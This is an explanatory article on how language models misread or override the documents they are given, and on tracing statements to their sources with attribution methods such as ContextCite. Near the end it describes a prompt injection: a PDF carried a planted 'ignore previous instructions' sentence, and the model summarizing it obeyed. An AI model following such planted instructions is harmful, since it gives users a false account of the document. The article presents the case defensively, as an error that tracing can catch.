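# Detecting when language models misread their context: source attribution and faithfulness evaluation

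## What does it mean for a language model to misread its context?

A language model is a program that continues text. Many people use one to ask questions about text they supply, such as a contract, a medicine leaflet or the results of a web search. This text is the context, and the user expects it to support the answer. It often does, but when it doesn't, the model may have misread the context, by taking something from it and getting it wrong, or invented something false or baseless that didn't come from it. Both errors read fluently, so someone who sees only the answer usually can't tell which one occurred. To distinguish them, we have to find out where the statement came from.

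### How a statement comes about

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write this down for a context C, a question Q and an answer R with tokens r₁, r₂ and so on. The probability of the next token is

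p(rᵢ | C, Q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

and the probability of the whole answer, p(R | C, Q), is the product of these terms. Everything to the right of the bar is text in front of the model: the context, the question and the answer so far. Training does not appear there because it is in p itself, the function whose billions of learned numbers (the weights) turn text into probabilities. Every token therefore depends on the document and on training at once, and nothing in the output marks which of them mattered more.

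The same paper also defines sources and statements. A source is one part of the context. It can be a whole document, a paragraph or a single word, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly work with sentences. A statement is any unbroken run of tokens in the answer, typically a sentence or a phrase.

How much a model relies on a document over its training varies widely, and small changes to the prompt can shift it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false sentence about a country's capital and then asked for the capital. Rephrasing the question alone could change the share of memorized answers by up to 95 percentage points. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, ran a similar test on larger commercial models. With one false sentence before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5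 98.4%. The rates fell to 7.6% and 6.1% on a subset of 100 questions where the prompt kept the false sentence but instructed the models to use their own knowledge.

These experiments force a model to choose between the document and its memory, but ordinary questions mostly don't, and models answer them using a mix of both. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous subjects with fictitious ones, keeping the reasoning that each question required. All nine models did worse on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, with drops of up to 15.7% on a single type of question. Yet the wrong answers were rarely the real-world facts. Training seems to have helped the models reason about familiar documents without supplying the answers. A statement can therefore depend on both the document and the model's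 memory, to varying degrees.

### True and faithful are different things

An answer is faithful if the supplied context supports it and factual if it is true of the world, and it can be either one without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document, "Paris" is unfaithful even though the games were held there, and the faithful answer, "On Mars", is false.

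Which standard should take priority depends on the task. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, imagine a model that is given a passage listing Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would mark this as an error because it contradicts the passage, but a researcher working on general question answering might well accept it. Faithfulness is the natural standard for somebody checking a contract, although a perfectly faithful model repeats every mistake in its documents.

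Automatic faithfulness scores grade an answer by whether the context supports it. That still leaves open how the answer came about.

### Four origins of a statement

Suppose a medicine leaflet contains two sentences: "Take one tablet a day. Patients with kidney disease should take one tablet every two days." A healthy adult asks how to take the tablets. The answer might contain any of these statements:

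| Origin | Example | Did the leaflet cause it? | Does the leaflet support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | "Take one tablet a day." | Yes | Yes |
| Misreading | "Take one tablet every two days." | Yes | No |
| In-weight knowledge | "Tablets are easier to swallow with water." | No | No |
| Invention | "Stop after six weeks." | No | No |

The misreading is hard to catch because its advice appears in the leaflet almost word for word. It omits the condition under which the advice holds, so a hurried reader who looks for "every two days" in the leaflet will find it and feel reassured.

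In-weight knowledge is what the model learned in training and can state without any context. When the leaflet doesn't support it, comparing the statement with the leaflet can't distinguish it from invention. That requires a check against the outside world, and until someone makes that check, the statement is unverified. A falsehood learned in training counts as an invention here, because the reader likewise has no passage to check. In-weight knowledge can also match the document. A model might recommend one tablet a day because that is common advice, in which case the leaflet supports the statement but did not cause it.

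Causing a statement is different from supporting it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls the search for what caused a statement contributive attribution and the search for what supports it corroborative attribution.

Ben Cohen-Wang, who led the work on context attribution at MIT, gives a hypothetical example in *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content* (MIT, 2024). A user asks an assistant how many parameters (learned numbers) GPT-4o has. The assistant searches the web, finds an article that gives a figure of 1 trillion for GPT-4, an older and larger model with a similar name, and reports that GPT-4o has 1 trillion parameters. The article may be right about GPT-4, but the assistant has attached the figure to the wrong model, much as the leaflet answer attached a dose to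 the wrong patient.

Someone who checked that answer by looking for support in the article would find no sentence that supports a claim about GPT-4o, and would naturally conclude that the model made the number up. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a search for support may find nothing when the model has misread its source, whereas a search for what caused the answer should lead to the misread sentence.

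"Misreading" in this sense describes a pattern of cause and support. It carries no claim about whether the model understands anything.

### The older pair: intrinsic and extrinsic

Researchers had terms for unfaithful output well before they could trace its causes. They call it hallucination and usually divide it into intrinsic and extrinsic types, a distinction that became standard through work on summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They define an intrinsic hallucination as one that misrepresents material from the article. For instance, one system's summary called Sadiq Khan, a likely candidate for mayor of London, a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the article lacks. Another summary correctly dated the election to 2016, though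 the article never gave that date.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, gave the wording that later papers mostly repeat. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination is output that the source can neither support nor contradict. If an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021, the error is intrinsic. If the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention, the addition is extrinsic.

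The older terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe how a summary compares with its source article, while "misreading" also makes a claim about what produced the summary. Intrinsic hallucinations therefore can't simply be equated with misreading, or extrinsic ones with invention. Maynez and colleagues described their categories as sorting hallucinations "by the information source", which sounds causal, but the three annotators for each summary saw only the article and the summary. They could see that the article mentioned Khan and the office of mayor. They could only guess from the shared words whether those mentions had led the system to write "former London mayor", though the guess may have been a good one.

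A model can contradict its context without misreading it, because the contradicting answer can come from training. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) describe a context that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998. They class the answer as intrinsic, which fits the standard wording because it contradicts the context. But 1998 is the real year, and the most likely explanation is that the model learned it in training and the sentence in the context had no effect. *ConvMem* (2026) records an actual output of this kind. The document had the name "Lev Yilmaz", but a system called MemAgent answered "Levni Yilmaz", which matched the answer label in the dataset. The paper infers from this match that the system's departure from the document was due to memorization.

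A misreading can also count as an extrinsic hallucination, a category that is supposed to cover inventions. The assistant took its parameter count for GPT-4o from an article that discusses only GPT-4. Because the article neither supports nor contradicts that count, the standard definition classes the answer as extrinsic.

This limits what published counts can show. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, annotators agreed that 63% to 72% of the summaries from each of four systems contained extrinsic hallucinations, and that 17% to 20% contained intrinsic ones. Even for these systems, which are long obsolete, the figures show only that additions outnumbered distortions, not that inventions outnumbered misreadings.

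The meanings of these terms have also shifted, so two papers that report an extrinsic rate may be counting different things. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) narrows "extrinsic" to output that neither the source nor an external knowledge base can verify. Bang and colleagues redefine it as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and Hajji and colleagues use it similarly. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) puts misinterpreting a document under "intrinsic", together with any other contradiction of the input.

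### Why the origin matters

In 2024 Air Canada had to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) opens with a version of the case, in which the chatbot gives the customer 90 days to claim under a rule that never existed. Readers can't tell from the answer alone whether such a chatbot has garbled a real fare policy or invented a rule, and the airline would need to know which before it could fix the problem.

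If the model misread a policy, staff can compare the passage with the answer in seconds. They might then rewrite the passage so that each condition stands next to the rule it governs, or remove a similar policy that the model confused with it. If the model invented the rule, staff need outside evidence to check the claim because no passage contains it. They can then supply the missing document or have the system decline to answer when it has no relevant document.

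When a model's in-weight knowledge overrides the document, a plain instruction can help a lot. Jeripity Venkata told five models to answer only from the document, and all five followed the document essentially every time, even where it contradicted well-known facts. The same instruction should do little for the GPT-4o error, because the model was already using the article.

Detection methods divide in a similar way. One popular method asks the model the same question several times and treats disagreement among the answers as a warning sign. Hajji and colleagues found, on six open models, that such methods caught extrinsic errors but generally missed intrinsic ones. Their categories differ from those in the table above, so the result carries over only loosely. Still, these methods could plausibly miss misreadings too, because a model that confuses two similar sentences may confuse them the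 same way every time.

Knowing that an answer came from the context rather than from training is useful but not enough to detect a misreading. Brink and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activations of three models to predict which of these two sources a model had used for an answer. Errors rose by up to about 70% when a model relied on an irrelevant passage for something it could have recalled, and by about 30% when it relied on memory for something only the passage contained. But many errors remained when the model used the right source. A misreading is one such error, and detecting it requires identifying the sentence the model used and comparing the model's statement with it.

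## What do models misread, and how often?

A misreading starts from something in the document but gets a detail wrong, such as a condition, a date, a name or a single word like "may". The table below sorts misreadings by what the model confuses. Three rows show real errors from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee), *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026). The other four rows are constructed examples.

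| What the model confuses | In the document | In the answer | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition under which something holds | "Employees must apply within 30 days. Self-employed people have 90 days." | To an employee: "You have 90 days to apply." | Constructed |
| The population or scope | At two weekly doses, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. | Llama 3.3 70B, in Peters and Chin-Yee |
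| The time | "Entry was free until 2024. It now costs £5." | "Entry is free." | Constructed |
| A similarly named entity | "Flight 117 leaves from gate 12. Flight 171 leaves from gate 30." | To a passenger on flight 117: "Go to gate 30." | Constructed |
| The strength of a claim | Chronic lung disease is one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. | Chronic lung disease explains the space. | Qwen3 8B, in Belem and colleagues |
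| An exception or negation | "The warranty covers every part except the battery." | "The warranty covers the battery." | Constructed |
| A term with its own definition | "Trademarks" means only the names in Exhibit A. The distributor must report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. | The distributor must report a similar name that is not in Exhibit A. | GPT-5.6-terra, in Wu and Xiao |

One sentence can belong in several rows. For example, Llama's claim about dulaglutide omits the doses and the 26-week limit, which are conditions, and adds the word "safe", which makes the claim stronger as well as broader. One caveat about the Trademarks row is that GPT-5.6-terra made the error without seeing the definition.

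Peters and Chin-Yee compared texts without tracing what caused each statement, as did Belem and colleagues. But a model that rephrases a finding almost certainly takes it from the text it was given, so misreading is the natural explanation for most of the errors they found.

### Claims that become broader

Peters and Chin-Yee measured how often summaries widen the scope of a finding. Ten models summarized abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and three of the ten also summarized 100 full medical articles, which made 4,900 summaries in all. The researchers then checked the results in each text for three features:

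- a generic claim, meaning a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which reaches beyond the sample that the scientists studied
- a recommendation, such as advising a therapy where the scientists only described its benefits

A text with at least one of these features had a "generalized" conclusion, and a text with none had a "restricted" one.

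DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. These net rates are the share of summaries with a generalized conclusion minus the share of original abstracts that already had one. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion, compared with 46 of DeepSeek's summaries under the simplest prompt (a net rate of 26%) and 93 of Llama's under another prompt (73%). The researchers also counted the individual summaries that generalized a restricted abstract, and the range for these three models was nearly the same, at 29% to 73%. The three Claude models had much lower net rates, between −1% and 20%.

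The researchers compared the models' summaries of full articles with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarize new research for other doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The odds are the number of summaries with such a conclusion divided by the number without one. If half of the experts' summaries had one, about 83% of the models' would, which is a large gap but far less than five times as many. The gap might have been smaller against writers in a university press office, who have more reason to oversell a finding.

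For these rates, Peters and Chin-Yee counted a summary as overgeneralized if it made a broader claim than the original text, whether or not that claim was justified. One abstract stated that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which counts as an overgeneralization although many readers would accept it. Most of the overgeneralizations seem to involve a change of tense. In the paper's breakdown for the four older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense in all eight combinations of model and prompt.

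The same coding can also understate a serious error. Another abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The researchers list this as a change of tense, but the summary also turned a correlation into a cause, which matters far more to someone deciding what to do. So the 73% is a poor estimate of how often a summary would mislead a doctor, though it does show that these models routinely dropped the limits scientists had put on their findings.

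Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, compared with simply asking for a summary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception; its net rate fell from 11% to 4%.

### Claims that become stronger or weaker

The models in that study date from March 2025 or earlier. Belem and colleagues ran a related test that included newer models, though mostly small ones. They asked five models to paraphrase 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They also had the models rewrite the findings in the style of *The New York Times* and simplify the radiology sentences for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether the original or the new version expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. It compared each pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory judgments counted as ties.

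The table gives the share of outputs in which the expressed certainty changed in either direction.

| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
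| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When Claude 4.5 Haiku paraphrased its own paraphrases, the share of radiology sentences that had become more certain grew from 20% after one round to 40% after five.

These rates include slight shifts, and people often disagree about what counts as one. When 129 people rated 240 of the pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The direction of the bias is therefore more believable than any single percentage. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so the model is a reasonable substitute for a human rater.

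The two studies conflict on whether to use temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the most probable next token. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, and they recommend it for high-stakes summaries. Belem and colleagues found that always picking the most probable token increased certainty distortion in the models they tested. The studies measured different things on different models, so both results may be right, but temperature 0 can't be a general fix.

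Some requests lead models to weaken claims instead. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs so that they would hold up under peer review. The paragraphs came from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. GPT-6-astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, writing that the claim did not hold, held only in a narrower form or still lacked proof. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%. When asked only to polish the text, GPT-6-astra retracted almost nothing.

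GPT-6-astra saw only the paragraph, but two PhD students later checked its rewrites against the full papers and found that the retractions mostly corrected claims the authors had overstated. These rewrites were unfaithful to the paragraph but often more accurate than it.

The opposite case, in which a model correctly reads an overstated paper and repeats its claims, is probably common too. *Narrative License*, a University of Pennsylvania page on how researchers describe their results, reports an analysis of 194,631 cross-sectional articles. Cross-sectional studies observe people at one point in time and usually can't establish causes, but on average 46% of the articles used causal language in the title or abstract.

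### Errors in answers drawn from many documents

Journalists often need to question many documents at once, not just summarize one abstract. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 300 documents, almost all news articles and legal documents, about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States. They put five questions, from very broad to very specific, to ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. They tested the tools with sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, but ChatGPT could take no more than 100.

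Of the 40 answers, 12 (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini (10 of 25 answers combined) and 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15). Because these samples are small and the tools also differ in how they handle documents, the result gives only weak support to the idea that a citation feature prevents errors.

Hagar and colleagues do not count distorted readings and inventions separately. Their percentages imply about 36 errors, most of which they describe as overinterpretation, with several fabricated quotations among the rest. One common pattern was a clear misreading in which the answer repeated a claim without saying who had made it. For example, a senator's opinion from a hearing was presented as a fact about TikTok's dangers. In the classification above, this is an error of strength.

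The other common pattern is harder to classify as misreading. The tools often described a document's purpose or audience, for instance by calling an article "written for a general audience", when nothing in the text stated this. Such a remark could be a guess based on the article's style, in which case the article caused it, or a stock phrase from training. The single annotator who coded the answers had only the text to go on and couldn't tell which. The study therefore doesn't show that most hallucinations in document work are misreadings, even though its description suggests this. It is more useful as a guide to where to look for errors, because names and numbers were mostly right and the errors were in the sentences that explained who had claimed what and why it mattered.

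### Conditions and familiar readings

Researchers have done less direct work on confused conditions, such as mixing up the doses that the leaflet gave for different patients. The closest test is *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which collects 200 questions whose answers depend on something the user left out. For example, the answer to "Who was the king of England in 1688?" is James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it. *CondAmbigQA* calls a qualification like "before the Glorious Revolution" a condition, meaning a constraint from the context that must hold for an answer to be correct.

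Each question came with 20 passages from Wikipedia. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered in three ways: directly, after listing the conditions they found in the passages, and with the correct conditions provided alongside the question. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 against reference answers.

| Model | Direct answer | Model lists conditions first | Correct conditions supplied |
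|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2 9B | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| GLM4 9B | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The models had the same passages in the first and middle columns but scored higher in the middle one, where they had to write the conditions down. This suggests they could find at least some of the conditions but apparently neglected them unless they had to write them down. Part of the gain may be an artifact, since the reference answers list one answer per condition and a response in the same layout would probably score better. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026, and an ambiguous question is harder to handle than one from a user who states plainly that they are a healthy adult. Still, the models scored low even when they had the correct conditions, which suggests that finding a condition and applying it are separate skills and that a model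 can fail at either.

Larger and newer models show a related weakness when a text resembles a familiar one. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. Human experts graded the answers against ideal ones, and Claude Fable 5 came first with 72.3% of the available marks. The paper describes a recurring error in which models gave a familiar interpretation without attending closely to the wording. The models overlooked changes of tense, missed alterations to famous passages, and settled on one meaning where the text allowed two.

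In one question, a speaker says they have a ton of backstory to share, and the listener replies, "Drop the lore man." The reply could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and the exchange doesn't make clear which. DeepSeek R1 chose the second meaning and described the listener as impatient. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the first and described the listener as friendly. Gemini mentioned the other meaning but dismissed it.

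Questions with misleading premises or altered wording were among the hardest. Models earned an average of 25.4% of the marks on them, against 39.7% on the whole benchmark. There were only 20 such questions, and the averages include two models that lacked the later training in answering questions and scored close to zero on almost everything. Foster and colleagues also don't count how many errors came from reading the familiar wording in place of the actual wording. Experts designed these questions as traps, so the scores can't serve as error rates for ordinary documents. They are still a reason to check passages that depart from the usual wording, such as one unusual clause in a standard contract.

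### When the model never saw the definition

Some wrong answers look like misreadings even though the model correctly read everything it was given. GPT-5.6-terra got the Trademarks question wrong when Wu and Xiao showed it the reporting clause without the definition, and right once they added the definition. The clause doesn't indicate that "Trademarks" has a narrow meaning. The first answer is consistent with the supplied context and wrong only about the full contract, so a faithfulness check against that context would probably pass it.

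This can easily happen in practice because many systems search a long document and give the model only a few passages. In Wu and Xiao's retrieval tests on commercial contracts, only 29% to 44% of the sets of retrieved passages included the relevant definition.

One controlled experiment used a made-up vocabulary for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with a new meaning, some were new words, and some were common words with their usual meaning. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25% for new words and 15% for words with their usual meaning. GPT-6-astra got 37%, 13% and 4% wrong, respectively. A redefined common word, unlike a new one, doesn't look unfamiliar, so it is easy to read in its usual sense.

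Supplying the definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 70% to 97% correct on these questions. When the model instead wrote its own explanation of each term without seeing the source, it reached only 71%, so it had been missing information that it could not have worked out.

On 1,500 questions about real contracts, GPT-5.6-terra answered 78.7% correctly without the definitions and 84.0% with them. Adding the definitions fixed 163 errors but turned 83 correct answers into wrong ones, leaving 240 wrong answers. Some of these are presumably misreadings. Others may come from definitions that refer to further parts of the contract, or from bad questions, since models wrote both the questions and the answer keys. One author reviewed 27 questions, most of which had already raised doubts, and found that 14 were invalid or lacked enough support in the source.

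Models can mostly apply a definition when the prompt states it outright. On 1,244 simpler questions that gave a word a new meaning, GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning 99.8% of the time and GPT-5.6-terra 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so only 63.0% of the time.

Asking again doesn't reliably expose a missing definition. DeepSeek V4 Flash first got 229 of the made-up questions wrong, and on 93 of them it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. For redefined common words, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Supplying the definition was the only dependable remedy in these tests.

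### When the model overrides the document

The other look-alike has the opposite cause. The model has the relevant sentence but follows what it learned in training instead. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this harmful factuality hallucination when the result is true but unfaithful to the source. Its example is a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A teacher who asks for a summary needs to see that mistake, and a model that writes "Chinese philosopher" hides it.

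The researchers planted false names, places and other details in 1,000 Wikipedia texts. In one method, they added random noise to the numbers that represent a name inside a language model and picked the closest word, which might turn Einstein into Bohr. In the other, they asked a model such as GPT-4o for a plausible substitute of the same type. They counted an override when a summary contained the original detail but not the planted one.

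With the noise method, GPT-4o's summaries overrode 5.35% of the planted details. But summaries are short, and 83% of the details appeared in neither their planted nor their original form. Among the details that did appear, GPT-4o restored the original about a third of the time. When a model had chosen the substitutes, the share was about a tenth. The noise method may produce odder replacements that look like mistakes, which a model would be more likely to correct.

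The same adjustment weakens another of the paper's findings. GPT-4o overrode 11.81% of the details in the first quarter of a text and 0.97% in the last quarter, which Li, Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that models are much more likely to correct early material. But GPT-4o's summaries also mention early material far more often. Among the details they mentioned, GPT-4o overrode about 41% in the first quarter and 21% in the last, so the difference is twofold instead of twelvefold.

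Larger models overrode the given text with their own knowledge more often than smaller models of the same family, probably because they have learned more facts. An instruction to use only the given text roughly halved the rate for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. All the models in this study are now old, and the newer ones that Jeripity Venkata tested accepted a single false sentence almost every time. But those models only had to answer a short question, and a summary gives a model more opportunity to correct the text without saying so.

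Benchmark scores can combine overrides with misreadings. *HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, includes FaithEval as a test of faithfulness to context. FaithEval uses documents that contradict common knowledge, documents that contradict each other and documents that lack the answer. A model that fails on the first kind has probably answered from its training. A model that fails on the second may have missed the conflict, and one that fails on the third has answered without any basis in the document. An average over the three is therefore a poor measure of how often the model misread.

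## How can tracing sources tell a misreading from an invention?

The document supports neither a misreading nor an invention, so to tell them apart we have to find out whether the document caused the statement. We can check support with only the document, the question and the answer, but checking cause also requires the model, to find out what it would have written if part of the document had been missing.

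### Support and cause, defined

Worledge and colleagues define both kinds of attribution with the same function, which they call an evaluator. It takes a stretch of the answer, z, and a source, s, and returns a score v(z, s) for how well s qualifies as an attribution for z. In corroborative attribution the score is 1 if s supports z and 0 if it doesn't. They list three common meanings of "supports":

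- exact match, where the words of z appear in s
- valid paraphrase, where z rewrites something in s and is true under the same conditions
- textual entailment, where z follows from s, given the question and the rest of the answer

Whether a checker finds support for a misreading depends on how it defines support. An exact-match evaluator would return 1 for the leaflet misreading, "Take one tablet every two days", because those words are in the leaflet. An entailment evaluator should return 0, because a dose for kidney patients implies nothing about the dose for a healthy adult. A checker will find no support for a misreading only if its definition of support takes into account the conditions in the source, such as which patients a dose is for.

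In contributive attribution, the score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how important the source s was to a particular model. In their main definition, Worledge and colleagues treat s as a training text and measure its importance by comparing the model with one that never trained on s. In an appendix, they suggest the version that matters here, which compares the answer with what the model would have written if s had been missing from the context. This version also takes far less computation, because removing a sentence from a prompt doesn't require retraining the model.

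A source's effect can be measured by removing it and checking either how probable the original words remain or whether the new answer still supports the original claim. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If it writes "3,475,000 meters" once a source is removed, the source may have affected the wording, but the claim is the same. If it writes "at least 3,000 kilometers", the claim has changed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure probability, so a source sentence can score high in their method partly because it supplied the phrasing.

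Whether a source supports an answer doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer. If two models both write "Take one tablet a day", the same leaflet sentence supports both. But one model may have taken the dose from the leaflet and the other from training, so a finding about what caused an answer holds only for the model and prompt that produced that answer.

### The cactus example

*Using ContextCite for LLM reliability*, a blog post by the researchers who built ContextCite, applies this to a real answer. ContextCite scores each sentence of a context by removing random sets of sentences and measuring how probable the model's statement remains. The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the Wikipedia article on cacti and asked, "Can you over-water a cactus?" Two statements in the answer had different origins.

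One of the model's statements was that over-watering can lead to root rot. ContextCite found no sentence in the article that was responsible for this plausible claim. When the researchers asked the same question without the article, the model again wrote that over-watering "can cause the roots to rot".

Together, the two results make knowledge stored in the model's weights by far the most likely source of the claim, though neither would be convincing alone. Attribution can miss a real cause, for instance when two sentences give the same information, and a model that can recall a fact may still have taken it from the document this time. The results don't show that the claim is true, and the researchers recommend checking it before relying on it.

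The article may even support the claim. Its current version notes that fungi and bacteria attack cacti particularly when the plants are over-watered, and describes the rot that some fungi cause. This passage covers rot in general and doesn't mention roots, so only a lenient checker would accept it as support. A tool that searched for support might well have returned it, and a reader would have concluded that the model got the claim there.

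The other statement recommended letting the soil "dry out between thorough waterings, especially during the winter season." This time ContextCite did identify sentences in the article. When the researchers read them, they saw that the model had repeated the advice almost word for word but attached it to the wrong season. The article gives this advice for the growing season and covers the dormant winter season separately. The leaflet answer made the same kind of mistake when it gave a healthy adult the dose for kidney patients.

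Misreading is the better description of the model's advice, though a less obvious one than the blog post suggests. The current article reports one grower's view that cacti need some water even in winter, and others' view that they can go without from November to March. A cactus that gets no water all winter dries out, so "especially during the winter" might pass as a loose summary of the second view. But "between thorough waterings" doesn't fit, because the article recommends thorough waterings only for the growing season.

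ContextCite only produced scores. The researchers identified the misreading themselves by comparing the high-scoring sentences with the answer. The scores gave them much less to read. In a related post on the same question and article, Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that only three sentences in the article scored far above the rest.

This is one example from a small model, chosen by the people who built the tool. It shows that tracing can expose a confused condition, but not how often it would.

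### From two answers to a diagnosis

The answers about cause and support combine into four diagnoses:

| | The context supports the statement | The context does not support the statement |
|---|---|---|
| The context caused the statement | Correct reading | Suspected misreading |
| The context did not cause the statement | Supported statement that may come from in-weight knowledge | Unverified statement |

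The advice about winter watering is a suspected misreading. The claim about root rot belongs in the bottom row, on the left or the right depending on how strictly the checker defines support.

A statement that the context supports but didn't cause can become an error when the document changes, even though the reader can confirm it in the current version. For example, if the manufacturer revises the leaflet from one tablet a day to two, a model that was repeating common advice may still recommend one.

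An unverified statement still needs a check against the outside world, since more tracing within the document won't show whether it is true.

The table uses the word "suspected" because some statements are caused by the context and unsupported by it, yet aren't misreadings. Some of these are sound inferences that draw on outside knowledge. Suppose the leaflet warns against combining the tablets with MAO inhibitors, an older class of antidepressants, and a user asks about phenelzine. The model answers that the tablets shouldn't be combined with phenelzine. The warning caused this answer but doesn't imply it without the fact that phenelzine is an MAO inhibitor, which the model supplied from training. The answer is correct and useful, but a strict check against the leaflet would still flag it. To clear the answer, a checker has to state the missing fact and verify it elsewhere.

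Another kind is an instruction that someone has planted in the document. *Using ContextCite for LLM reliability* gives an example in which a model summarized a PDF of "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the Transformer, and included the claim that "GPUs are all you need". ContextCite traced this claim to a sentence, absent from the original paper, that told the model to ignore its previous instructions and report that, according to the paper, only GPUs matter. The model had followed this sentence rather than misread it, so the right response was to throw the file away and download a clean copy.

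Anyone who reads the traced sentence can tell these cases apart almost immediately, but a program that only combines a cause score with a support score would report all of them as misreadings.

The "correct reading" cell can also include misreadings, because the sentence that caused a statement may not be the one that supports it. Suppose the leaflet also tells patients over 65 to take one tablet every two days, and a healthy 70-year-old asks about the dose. A model that took its answer from the sentence about kidney disease would be right by luck, and the same mistake could give another patient the wrong dose. To catch this, a checker has to test whether the sentence that caused the statement also supports it, not just whether some sentence in the document does.

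### Why the model's own citations are not enough

Many assistants print citations next to their statements, but these don't reliably show which sources influenced the answer, so tracing is still necessary. A model writes a marker such as "[2]" in the same way as any other token, so passage 2 may not have influenced the sentence before it. Some systems finish the answer first and then search for passages that fit it, so their citations can't reflect how the answer was produced.

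Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give a definition of what a citation would have to do. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model search results to answer from.) A citation that links a statement to a document is faithful if

- the document is among those that the system retrieved,
- the document supports the statement, and
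- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Most earlier evaluations tested only whether the cited source supports the claim, which Wallat and colleagues call the correctness of a citation. Under their definition, a citation must be correct to be faithful, but correctness alone is not enough.

This definition also means that a misreading can never have a faithful citation. If the model had cited the leaflet's sentence about kidney disease for its wrong dose, the citation would have identified the true cause but still been unfaithful, because the sentence doesn't support that dose. Yet that is the most useful citation a checker could get. Detecting misreadings therefore requires separate verdicts on support and cause, which a single label of "faithful" or "unfaithful" combines.

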